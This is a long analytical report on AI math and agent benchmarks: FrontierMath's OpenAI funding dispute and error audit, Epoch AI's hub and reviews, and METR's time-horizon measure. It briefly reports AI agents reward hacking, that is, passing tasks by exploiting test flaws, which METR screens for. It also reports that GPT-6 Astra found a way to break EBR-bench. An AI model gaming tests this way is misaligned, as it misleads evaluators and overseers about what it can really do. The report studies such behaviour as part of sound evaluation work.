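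In Tiers 1 to 3, which have more problems, the gap is reversed. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 whose solutions Epoch AI withheld. Epoch AI reported that the difference was not statistically significant. With samples of this size, the result is compatible with OpenAI's access to solutions being associated with anything from a score about 4 points lower to one about 25 points higher. A difference in difficulty is a less likely explanation here than in Tier 4, because Epoch AI planned to choose this holdout at random. The comparison covers only access to Epoch AI's solutions, since OpenAI had the statements of all 290 problems and could have written its own solutions to the withheld ones.

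These results can't settle how the December 2024 version of o3 reached 25%, because they don't include that version. The question matters less for the newest models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, writes that OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the corrected version of Tier 4. That version has 41 private problems, so the score corresponds to 40 solved. With only one miss, the model must have solved nearly all of the held-out problems, which it could not have done by memorising the visible answers.

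### The critics' case and Epoch AI's response

Gary Marcus, a sceptic of claims that human-level AI is near, told Meyer's colleague that OpenAI's presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful". He wanted OpenAI to say what advantage its arrangement with Epoch AI had given it, and whether it had trained on the problems directly or indirectly. Others pointed out that about a quarter of the original problems were in the easiest tier, near the level of secondary-school competitions. OpenAI had not said which tiers o3's correct answers came from, so the public could not tell whether its 25% score reflected progress on research mathematics.

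Contributors and commenters on LessWrong aimed more of their criticism at Epoch AI. Some thought a verbal promise was far too weak and asked for a written one, although one contributor doubted that even a written promise could be enforced. Others objected that Epoch AI had given a leading AI company an unusually good tool for improving its models. Mathematicians who thought they were helping the public monitor AI might not have agreed to that.

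Epoch AI accepted the criticism about disclosure but defended the partnership. It said a benchmark of this size is expensive, and that it had approached several potential funders before OpenAI agreed to pay. Besiroglu argued that AI companies benefit from having a test their models have not been trained on. This is a reasonable argument about OpenAI's long-term interest, but a company about to launch a model also has a short-term interest in a high score.

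Epoch AI had an interest in the scores as well. In October 2025 it reported projections of FrontierMath performance reaching 70% in the first half of 2026. It was forecasting the results of a test that it had designed and graded, and that OpenAI, a leading competitor on the test, had paid for. The forecast gave Epoch AI no obvious reason to favour OpenAI over other developers, but readers who wanted to check it had to trust Epoch AI's grading, because the contract prevented anyone else from inspecting the private problems.

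In January 2025 Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish the same information. Its later reports on OpenAI's models give the number of problems OpenAI can see, with separate scores for the problems it can and cannot see. When xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model in July 2025, Epoch AI disclosed the payment and said that it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would publish the result whatever it was. It then published Grok 4's score of 2% on Tier 4.

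Epoch AI also changed how it funds and shares some of its newer tests. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the collection of unsolved problems that Epoch AI added to the FrontierMath family in 2026. Nobody knew the answers when the collection was released, so they could not leak. In its *FrontierMath* announcement for the collection, Epoch AI offers paid access to the programs that check proposed solutions, and commits to granting that access uniformly and never exclusively to one company. The terms for the original benchmark have not changed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the version that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026.

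## FrontierMath's errors, correction and replacement

In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in FrontierMath. It had been publishing scores on the faulty version for 19 months. Within three months of the correction, the best models came close to a perfect score on the corrected test. Epoch AI now also tests models on math problems that nobody had solved when it chose them.

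### How the estimated error rate rose

The first estimate, from November 2024, was that about 5% of problems had errors. Besiroglu and colleagues considered this comparable to the error rate in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled images, and promised more review and larger rewards for reporting mistakes. In October 2025, Epoch AI gave its original estimate as 7%. It knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems but used 10% as a cautious estimate.

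On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right, but waited for people to check them before publishing new scores. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the final counts in its changelog.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
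| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems left | 295 | 43 | 338 |

A third of 350 is about 117 problems, 30 fewer than the final 147. The later checks must therefore have found errors that the first round of flags missed, or counted less serious ones. Stewart calls the errors "small but critical". If an official solution loses a factor of two, a program that grades by exact match will reject every correct answer.

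Sampling luck can't explain the early estimate. If 42% of problems had errors, a random sample of just 20 would contain at most one faulty problem about once in 3,500 tries. Problems added later can't explain much either. If only 5% of the 180 problems in an early version were faulty, 119 of the other 120 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 would have to be faulty to reach the audited total.

The most likely explanation is that the early reviewers missed most of the errors, catching perhaps one in eight. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, so few reviewers could have solved the problems from scratch, and someone who only reads a solution can easily accept a plausible but wrong step. AI models were little help in 2024, when they could solve almost none of the problems. Their low scores also hid the errors, because a model is marked wrong both when a problem is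 too hard and when the official answer is incorrect. By 2026 models could solve many of the problems, so reviewers could look for errors where a capable model disagreed with the answer key.

Using AI to find errors is risky because replacing an official answer with one that a model proposed will raise models' scores whether or not the new answer is right. A mistake that the model and the original author both made will probably go unnoticed. The human review was therefore essential to the correction.

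### What a faulty answer key does to a trend

If a third of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, and models never give those wrong answers, a model that solves every problem correctly scores 67%. The table shows five successive hypothetical models.

| Model | Problems solved correctly | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20% |
| B | 60% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 60% |
| D | 99% | 66% |
| E | 100% | 67% |

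The models have finished the test, but a forecaster who sees only the published scores would conclude that progress had nearly stopped with a third of it unsolved. They might guess that the remaining problems need some new kind of reasoning.

Something similar may have happened in October 2025, when Epoch AI tried to estimate how much of FrontierMath existing models could solve. It pooled all its runs and found that at least one model had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, or 57%. Repeated attempts produced fewer and fewer new solutions. Doubling GPT-5's attempts from one to two added 5.4 percentage points, but doubling them from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI then picked ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and ran each 100 more times, without success. It estimated that even unlimited attempts would leave about 30% of the problems unsolved. Subtracting 10 percentage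 points for errors left 20% that were probably too hard for models at the time.

The audit removes the basis for that last figure. It found errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, so wrong answers and faulty questions could account for all of the 30%. The audit left 172 of the 300 problems (57%) unchanged, the same share that models had already solved. The match is partly coincidence, because some of the errors were probably ambiguities that a model could resolve as the author intended, and models had surely missed some sound problems. But the October data could not show that any sound problem was beyond the models' ability.

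OpenAI's models did better on the Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI held out than on those OpenAI could see. The errors may also explain this difference, if more of the faulty problems were in the visible group. Faulty problems could also help detect cheating, since a model that kept giving the original wrong answers would probably have learned them from the answer key.

### Scores on the corrected version

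Scores rose for all models on the corrected version, and Stewart reports that their ranking stayed similar. This is to be expected, because every capable model loses the same point when an official answer is wrong. The errors therefore did not badly mislead people who used FrontierMath to decide which model was best at mathematics, but they did badly mislead people who used it to judge how far AI had come or when it would reach some level.

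Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the new tables in June 2026, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of 48 problems, or 38%, on the old Tier 4. Plotting the old and new Tier 4 scores as one line would show a jump of 50 points from GPT-5.4 Pro to Fable 5.

The correction explains at most about 35 of those points. At best, GPT-5.4 Pro would keep its 18 solved problems and gain all 12 corrected ones, solving 30 of the 41 private problems in version 2, or 73%. The remaining 15 points would have to come from a better model or a luckier run.

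Fable 5 scored 88%, giving the official answer to 36 of the 41 Tier 4 problems. Anthropic had no access to the solutions, and the problems are designed to be almost impossible to guess, so most of the new answer key is probably right. This evidence would be weaker if reviewers had taken their corrections from a closely related model.

Tier 4 did not separate the best models for long. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described the test as saturated. henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that by 22 September GPT-6 Astra had also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved. One problem is worth 2.4 points, so a future model can beat Astra's score by at most that much. As of December Epoch AI listed no further corrections.

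### Credit and blame for the correction

Epoch AI found the errors in its own test, published an embarrassing figure for them and kept the old version online for comparison. A group that only collected other people's scores could not have done this. Nobody else could have audited the whole benchmark, because the problems were secret and Epoch AI had withheld some even from OpenAI. Secrecy kept the problems out of training data, but it also meant that thousands of mathematicians could not check the answers.

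That made Epoch AI's own checking more important, but the checking was slow. Readers had no warning of errors on this scale for 18 months, until the notice of May 2026. Other organisations republished the figures. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) still showed the old series in April, less than a month before the notice.

Epoch AI could probably have found many of the errors sooner. The answers are hard to guess, so if two models from different companies gave the same rejected answer, that would have been a strong sign that the answer key was wrong. Epoch AI kept models' replies and could have searched them for such cases. In October 2025 it had a large set of problems that no model had solved in any attempt, and it treated them mainly as evidence about the limits of AI.

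The correction also affected Epoch AI's own forecast of a 70% score in the first half of 2026. That score may have been unreachable with the old answer key. With the new key, Fable 5 exceeded it by 17 points, less than three weeks before the deadline. The errors were real, and there is no sign that Epoch AI timed or shaped the audit to make its forecast come true. But anyone scoring the forecast has to decide which version of the benchmark to use, and Epoch AI made both versions as well as the forecast.

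### Open Problems

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), published a week before the May notice, argues that the usual design for a reasoning test is obsolete. Such tests use text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that experts can do in several hours. FrontierMath's successors still use text and automatic grading, but their problems are ones that experts have failed to solve.

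FrontierMath: Open Problems began as a pilot with 14 problems and has since grown to 50. One is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular kind of symmetry. A computer can quickly check a proposed polynomial, but no known method can find one. Epoch AI asked the mathematicians who contributed the pilot problems how long the best-placed person would need for an even chance of success, and their guesses ranged from a week to ten years.

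Each problem has its own checking program, so there is no answer key that could contain errors. The programs can still be faulty, and Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs were not reliable enough. Some problems may also have no solution. The FAQ in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* puts that share at between 10% and 40%. A future plateau would therefore be as ambiguous as the one in 2025, although readers now know about this possible cause in advance.

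Epoch AI retires each problem once somebody solves it, because later models could look up the answer. It therefore counts solved problems instead of giving each model a percentage score. Epoch AI also assigns each problem one of four levels of importance beforehand, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough", and the count is most informative when read alongside these levels. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes the solution of a problem at the lowest level, a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 and had tried several times to prove.

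Epoch AI also wrote down in advance the reasons it would discount a solution, such as heavy human help, a forgotten earlier result that supplied most of the answer, or a huge computer search. Because Epoch AI both runs the test and interprets the results, this is a useful safeguard against changing the standard after seeing who has succeeded.

### Erdős problems and OpenAI's proofs

FrontierMath Erdős, launched on 1 September 2026, returns to a percentage score. It consists of 68 conjectures that Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult from 652 that were still open. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

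A Lean proof prevents the kind of error that affected the original FrontierMath, provided the conjecture is correctly translated into Lean. Google DeepMind's public library supplied 50 of the translations. AI produced the other 18 and Bloom reviewed them, but Epoch AI warns in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that some may contain mistakes.

Requiring proofs in Lean also makes the test harder than the mathematics alone would. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős question, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, its written proof took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the written proof could cite. A low score may therefore understate what a model can do, as scores on the faulty FrontierMath did.

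In the first results, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and four other models solved none. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI enforced the spending limit using an older model's prices. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and its failed attempts had actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra also solved a third problem in that run, but they did not count it because its true cost was $405. They add that Astra was given only the incorrect budget figures and might have used its budget differently with the correct ones.

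Astra solved more problems when Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. It solved five in all, at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the standard run. Epoch AI concluded in September that AI breakthroughs of this kind were "real but still fairly uncommon".

The next month OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which settled many of the 68 problems at once. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 as solved by 29 October, a quarter of the benchmark within two months of its launch. Astra's 3% score accurately measured one model on a fixed budget, but it gave forecasters little indication of how soon the problems would be solved.

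The published proofs will eventually enter training data. They had not affected the scores by then, because no model Epoch AI had tested had a knowledge cutoff later than June 2026. For later models, Epoch AI plans to drop the problems solved before a model's training ended and compare all models on the rest. If it dropped all 17, 51 problems would remain, and all five original models would score zero because both of Astra's successes would be removed. A new model that solved two of the remaining 51 would score 4%, barely more than Astra's original 3%, even though the remaining problems are probably harder.

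## Epoch's Benchmarking Hub and its reviews of other benchmarks

FrontierMath is one of dozens of tests on Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub, and other organisations made most of the rest. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself under one documented procedure and copies the scores for the others from outside sources. In October 2026 it began publishing verdicts on the quality of benchmarks, although it makes benchmarks itself.

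### What Epoch AI runs and what it collects

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 tests from the Hub used in its combined capability index. Epoch AI runs 13 of them and collects scores for the other 46. The 13 include four versions of FrontierMath, the MirrorCode programming test and EBR-bench, which is based on a board game. They also include tests made by others, such as GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. The other 46 include ARC-AGI, Aider Polyglot and BALROG.

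Epoch AI collects scores for tests that resemble economically valuable work, have a careful evaluator and would cost too much to run in-house. Stewart reported nine such additions to the Hub in June 2026 and another 13 in early July.

Epoch AI runs its own evaluations with Inspect, a software package for testing models. On the simpler tests, it asks every model to reason step by step, gives no worked examples and adds no background instructions. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and eight times on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems. Each model runs at its developer's default temperature, so temperatures can differ between models.

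Anyone who passes a bot check can open the full records of Epoch AI's in-house runs, with two exceptions. Epoch AI hides the MATH Level 5 records because of a copyright question, and it shows FrontierMath records only for ten public problems. Readers can therefore check its grading of GPQA Diamond, which other people wrote, much more thoroughly than its grading of FrontierMath.

Testing every model the same way can still produce misleading scores. Three older models score between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they often failed to give their answers in the required format and Epoch AI's grading program gives no credit for such answers. If a trend line starts with such models, some of its early rise comes from better formatting rather than a better ability to answer science questions.

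Epoch AI knows less about the scores it collects from other sources than about those from its own tests. Where it can, it takes collected scores from the benchmark's official leaderboard and relies on the benchmark's maker to have verified them. It records the source of every score, so readers can at least tell the two kinds apart.

### Why testers get different scores for one model

Prompts and temperature now matter less than they used to on simple tests. Epoch AI found scores ranging from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, a difference that was not statistically significant. Scaffolds matter much more, producing gaps of up to 11 and 15 points on SWE-bench Verified.

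How a tester accesses the model can matter as much. Many companies host open models (those whose developers let others download and run them), and Epoch AI tested several of these models through different hosts, keeping everything else constant. Every model's scores varied by host. Some hosts refused requests when busy, and others cut replies short. One host never received the setting for how hard the model should reason, so low, medium and high effort all gave the same result.

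This experiment overstates the problem for the Hub because it counted every failed request as a wrong answer, while Epoch AI's staff almost always fix such errors before publishing Hub scores. But hosts also ran the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, and Epoch AI often tests models on the day they come out. So an open model's first independent score may be too low, which would make open models look further behind closed ones than they are.

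Even the programming interface can change a score. On tau-bench, in which a model deals with a simulated user, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. According to the Hub's documentation, Epoch AI uses the older interface for OpenAI's models, which may lower their scores by a few points on some tests.

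Testers also sometimes leave out part of a test. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score from 67% to 71% on the full set, depending on how it did on the missing 23.

### Trend lines built from developers' own reports

Developers' reported scores are sometimes close to independent results. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

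| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. However, the comparison could have missed a small bias, because a gap had to reach about 4 to 6 points, depending on the model, to count as significant. Most of that margin allows for chance in the selection of the test's 198 questions, even though both testers used the same ones.

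Mistral's figure came from a third party. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average excess was 1.1 points. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch AI's, six or more of the seven would be higher about one time in 16, so this is only weak evidence of a small upward bias. The sample included only one model per developer, which left out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose published score was ten points above Epoch AI's.

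Evaluators can also agree on scores most easily on tests like GPQA Diamond, where the model needs no tools or scaffold. On FrontierMath, where the model does use tools, OpenAI reported 25% for o3, while Epoch AI measured about 10%.

A constant excess in developers' reported scores does little harm to a trend line, because it raises the line without changing its slope. The slope becomes wrong when the excess changes over time. Suppose the best model scores 50% one year and the next year's best model scores 60% with the same scaffold. If the second model's developer instead reports 71% using a scaffold tuned to that model, the apparent gain is 21 points rather than 10.

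Some forecasters would want to count the 21 points as progress, because people use a model together with its scaffold, and better scaffolds are part of what makes AI more useful each year. A fixed scaffold may also hold back newer models that could do more with better tools. But these forecasters would have to count scaffolds in both years, and a developer's launch announcement rarely includes results for last year's rival model in this year's best scaffold.

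Independent runs are most valuable for long tasks that use tools, because scaffolds and computing limits affect those results most. These tests are also the most expensive to run, and cost is one reason Epoch AI collects scores from others. The Hub includes some expensive in-house tests, such as MirrorCode, but its documented procedure covers fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks in the index.

### Benchmark Reviews

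Running every model 16 times under a uniform procedure makes scores more precise, but it does not correct flaws in the test itself, such as wrong official answers. Epoch AI announced Benchmark Reviews on 8 October 2026, four months after it corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Stewart describes the aim as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality.

Reviewers rate each benchmark Verified, Flawed or Not enough information. In the batch that Mantell and Stewart reported on 23 October, one benchmark was rated Verified, three Flawed and four Not enough information. Eight benchmarks are too few to show how common flaws are, especially as reviewers may start with tests they already doubt. Reviewers could not judge half of them, which suggests that poor documentation is also a problem.

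*BetterBench* (2024), an earlier project, graded benchmarks in more detail, scoring 24 of them against 46 criteria drawn from expert interviews and published research. It defined a good benchmark as interpretable, usable and clear about its purpose and scope. Criteria like these reward careful design and documentation, but they can miss wrong answers in a benchmark's answer key. FrontierMath had expert authors, a review process and a published error estimate, and would probably have done well on many of these criteria in 2025.

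A single verdict also doesn't show what a benchmark is good for. Rating the old FrontierMath "Flawed" would have been a fair warning to a forecaster but too harsh for someone choosing between two models.

### A machine audit of 168 benchmarks

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) looked for faults in individual tasks from 168 benchmarks. The benchmarks came from recent model launches and from papers accepted at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. One AI agent gathered the files for each task. A second, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, checked the instructions, the software environment and the grading. This second agent had to cite the file that supported each finding and suggest a fix.

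The agent reported a major fault, meaning one that makes a task unsolvable, in 8,819 of 34,285 tasks, or 25.7%. Another 15.1% had only minor faults. The 25.7% is a share of tasks, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the benchmarks are bad and the rest sound. Rates differed widely by subject:

| Subject | Tasks with a major fault |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 13.2% |
| Coding | 14.1% |
| Use of tools by agents | 20.6% |
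| Professional work | 38.4% |
| Medicine | 41.5% |
| Safety and alignment | 42.2% |

Mathematics came out best because most of its tasks have a definite answer and need no special software. But the answer key can still be wrong even when the task is clear, as happened with FrontierMath.

The auditing agent made many mistakes. Wang and colleagues checked its findings against faults that people had recorded in three benchmarks, using an earlier Claude model. On Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, the agent found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers had fixed. Across the three benchmarks, 41% to 58% of its findings closely matched a recorded fault. Some of the rest were probably real faults that nobody had recorded. The researchers reviewed 11 findings on Terminal-Bench 2 that the maintainers had not covered and confirmed eight.

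False alarms and missed faults partly cancel out in the total. On the three benchmarks, the agent reported 24, 28 and 27 faults, while people had recorded 21, 24 and 12. If it overcounted by the same proportions everywhere, the true share of badly faulty tasks would be between about 11% and 22%. This estimate is crude because the human lists were incomplete and all three tests involve running code. Even the low end is enough to distort scores near the top of a benchmark.

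Removing the tasks judged faulty raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and on Terminal-Bench 2 by 9.6%, and changed the ranking of models. The higher scores alone don't show that the tasks were faulty, because removing hard but valid tasks would also raise scores. The maintainers' own repairs are better evidence, because the maintainers made them without seeing the agent's findings.

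Human review does not always lower the estimated share of broken tasks. In July 2026 OpenAI combined automated screening with human review of SWE-bench Pro, another coding test, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. OpenAI had an interest in a high estimate, since its models look better if some of their failures are due to flaws in the test.

### A maker of benchmarks as judge

Epoch AI has useful experience for reviewing benchmarks. It has seen its own careful review miss most of FrontierMath's errors, and it holds many models' full replies to its in-house tests. Such records help reviewers find faults. Wang and colleagues found more when their agent could read recorded attempts than when it had only the task files. Epoch AI doesn't have these records for the benchmarks it collects from others unless their makers share them.

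Epoch AI also competes with the groups whose benchmarks it reviews. It pays for most of its benchmarking with general philanthropic money, but it accepts dedicated grants and commissions for particular tests. If it rates another group's coding benchmark "Flawed", a funder could give the next commission to Epoch AI instead. Even an honest reviewer who has spent a year designing a test one way will tend to see other designs as mistakes.

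Epoch AI has disclosed problems with its own tests, which counts in its favour. It published the FrontierMath error rate, and in the newsletter that launched Benchmark Reviews it also reported that GPT-6 Astra had found a way to break EBR-bench. But Epoch AI chose when to make both disclosures, and a rival whose benchmark gets a Flawed verdict has no such control.

Private tests are harder to treat fairly. An outside reviewer of the original FrontierMath would have seen only the 12 public problems out of 350, and could hardly have reached any verdict except "Not enough information". Epoch AI's staff can read all the problems. If they used this access to verify their own test, a rival with a private test could get the same verdict only by giving its problems to Epoch, a competitor. An independent reviewer who had access to both tests and was bound to secrecy would put them on equal terms.

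The verdicts could also affect Epoch AI's forecasts if it used them to decide which benchmarks to keep in its index. The index currently includes both the old, faulty versions of FrontierMath and the corrected ones. This may be justified, since older models may have scores only on the old version. But if Epoch AI dropped another group's benchmark for similar faults, it would need to explain the difference in treatment.

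Readers would not have to trust the reviewer as much if each fault came with evidence. Wang and colleagues released their findings task by task, so a benchmark's maker can check the line of code or the answer in question and show where the auditor made a mistake.

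## METR's time horizon: measuring AI in hours of human work

If an AI model has a time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Most tests on Epoch AI's Hub give a percentage, which means little to a reader who doesn't know the test. A time horizon in hours is easier to understand but takes much more work to produce. METR does most of that work itself, including collecting the tasks, timing people on them, and deciding which AI runs count as cheating.

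### Why METR chose human working time

When METR announced the measure in March 2025, it argued that AI agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than performing any single step. If so, the length of a task should predict whether a model can do it, and in METR's data it did. The best models of the time succeeded at almost all tasks that took people less than four minutes, and at fewer than a tenth of those that took more than about four hours.

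Kwa and colleagues also read the records of 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from 2023 and 32 by OpenAI's later o1. In 12 of its failures, the GPT-4 model kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did this in only two. Recovering from mistakes matters more in long tasks because there are more chances for something to go wrong. However, o1 gave up too early more often than the GPT-4 model did. The comparison is rough because o1 failed on harder tasks.

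Human time also has no maximum, and it can place tasks on one scale even when their difficulty varies too much for an ordinary benchmark to usefully include them all. For example, a person takes about three seconds to pick out the shell script from four file names, nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and eight hours to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

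*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls human time a "common currency" for different kinds of task, but points out that it doesn't consistently match how hard tasks are for AI. AI models can fail at simple spatial puzzles that people solve quickly, and can quickly finish some jobs that would take people an extremely long time. METR's time horizons would be different if its suite contained more of either kind. The match may be inconsistent even within software work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

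The idea came partly from forecasting. METR credits the researcher Richard Ngo, who had proposed describing AI systems by how long a person would need to match them, and an earlier forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra. Few benchmark makers start by asking what a forecaster could extrapolate, so combining forecasting with benchmark building produced a new kind of data.

### The tasks and the people who timed them

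The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources.

| Source | Tasks | Human time per task | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software atomic actions (SWAA) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in a software developer's work |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software tasks |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Research engineering in machine learning |

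METR wrote the SWAA tasks to measure models from before 2023, which could complete few tasks that take a person more than a minute. A program scores every task in the suite.

Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and a model that can do one can often do the others. To keep large families from dominating the result, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine therefore counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

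The human baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. METR based its original estimates on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

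METR sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The ordinary average would be two and a half hours. The geometric mean is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and one very slow person raises it less than they would raise the ordinary average.

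People succeeded in 95% of attempts at SWAA tasks but only 51% of attempts (286 of 558) at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR leaves out failed attempts when it averages completion times. Some of the people who failed would presumably have needed much longer than those who succeeded, so the hardest tasks may take longer than their official times. METR had no human times to use for 21 HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated them.

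RE-Bench differs because its tasks are open-ended. A person or model tries to get the best possible result, such as the fastest program. METR rates each task at eight hours and counts a model's run as a success if its score matches the average that people reached in seven to nine hours.

### Running the models and checking for cheating

METR publishes new results on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which also describes how staff test a model. They first use a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Then they run the model on a larger, separate set of tasks, so they can't tune the scaffold to the tasks that count toward the result.

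METR picks a scaffold to suit each model, while Epoch AI tries to hold its set-up constant. METR's trend line therefore counts some scaffold improvements as AI progress. That is reasonable for a group that wants early warning of what AI agents can do, but it makes the result depend on how much effort staff put into each model.

The model attempts every task six times, within limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. The original study used about eight attempts per task. A test takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs could finish in a day, but software breaks, tasks need repair and staff have to check the results.

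Much of the checking is for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test without doing the task. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual reading to find suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. These decisions matter most for the longest tasks, because there are few such tasks and each one has a large effect on the best models' results.

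METR publishes its data and analysis code, so anyone can refit the curves. But some of its tasks are private, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether staff judged an individual run correctly.

### From successes and failures to a number of hours

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the length of the task:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

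Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

The formula resembles those of item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together on one scale. Kwa and colleagues set difficulty in advance, based on how long tasks take humans, rather than estimating it from the AI models' results, so the result is in hours.

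The same curve gives the time horizon for any other success rate. Rearranging the formula shows that the odds of success, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, are (h/t)^β. At 80% the odds are four to one, and solving for t gives

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and β is 1, its 80% horizon is a quarter of that, or 3 hours. If β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is only about 71 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a great deal in how far a user could rely on them.

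| Length of task | Success if β = 1 | Success if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 82% |
| 3 hours | 80% | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 20% | 30% |

The model with the lower slope is less reliable on short tasks but more likely to succeed at very long ones. In the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.8 to 1.

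METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, although many employers would want that level of reliability. For the 12-hour model, the formula would give 7 minutes if β is 1 and 20 seconds if β is 0.6. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result badly.

### Error margins and the trend

METR estimates its margin of error with a bootstrap, a method that repeats an analysis on random resamples of the data. For each resample, METR draws task families at random, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, so some get picked more than once and others not at all. It refits the curve to each of 10,000 resamples and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

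The range shows roughly how much a time horizon might have changed if METR had collected different tasks of the same kind. It doesn't allow for errors that affect the whole suite, such as baseliners who are all slower than the people a reader has in mind.

METR then fits its trend line to the leading models' horizons. In the March 2025 study, these rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, a 3,300-fold increase in a little over six years. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were much shorter but had a similar doubling time of 204 days.

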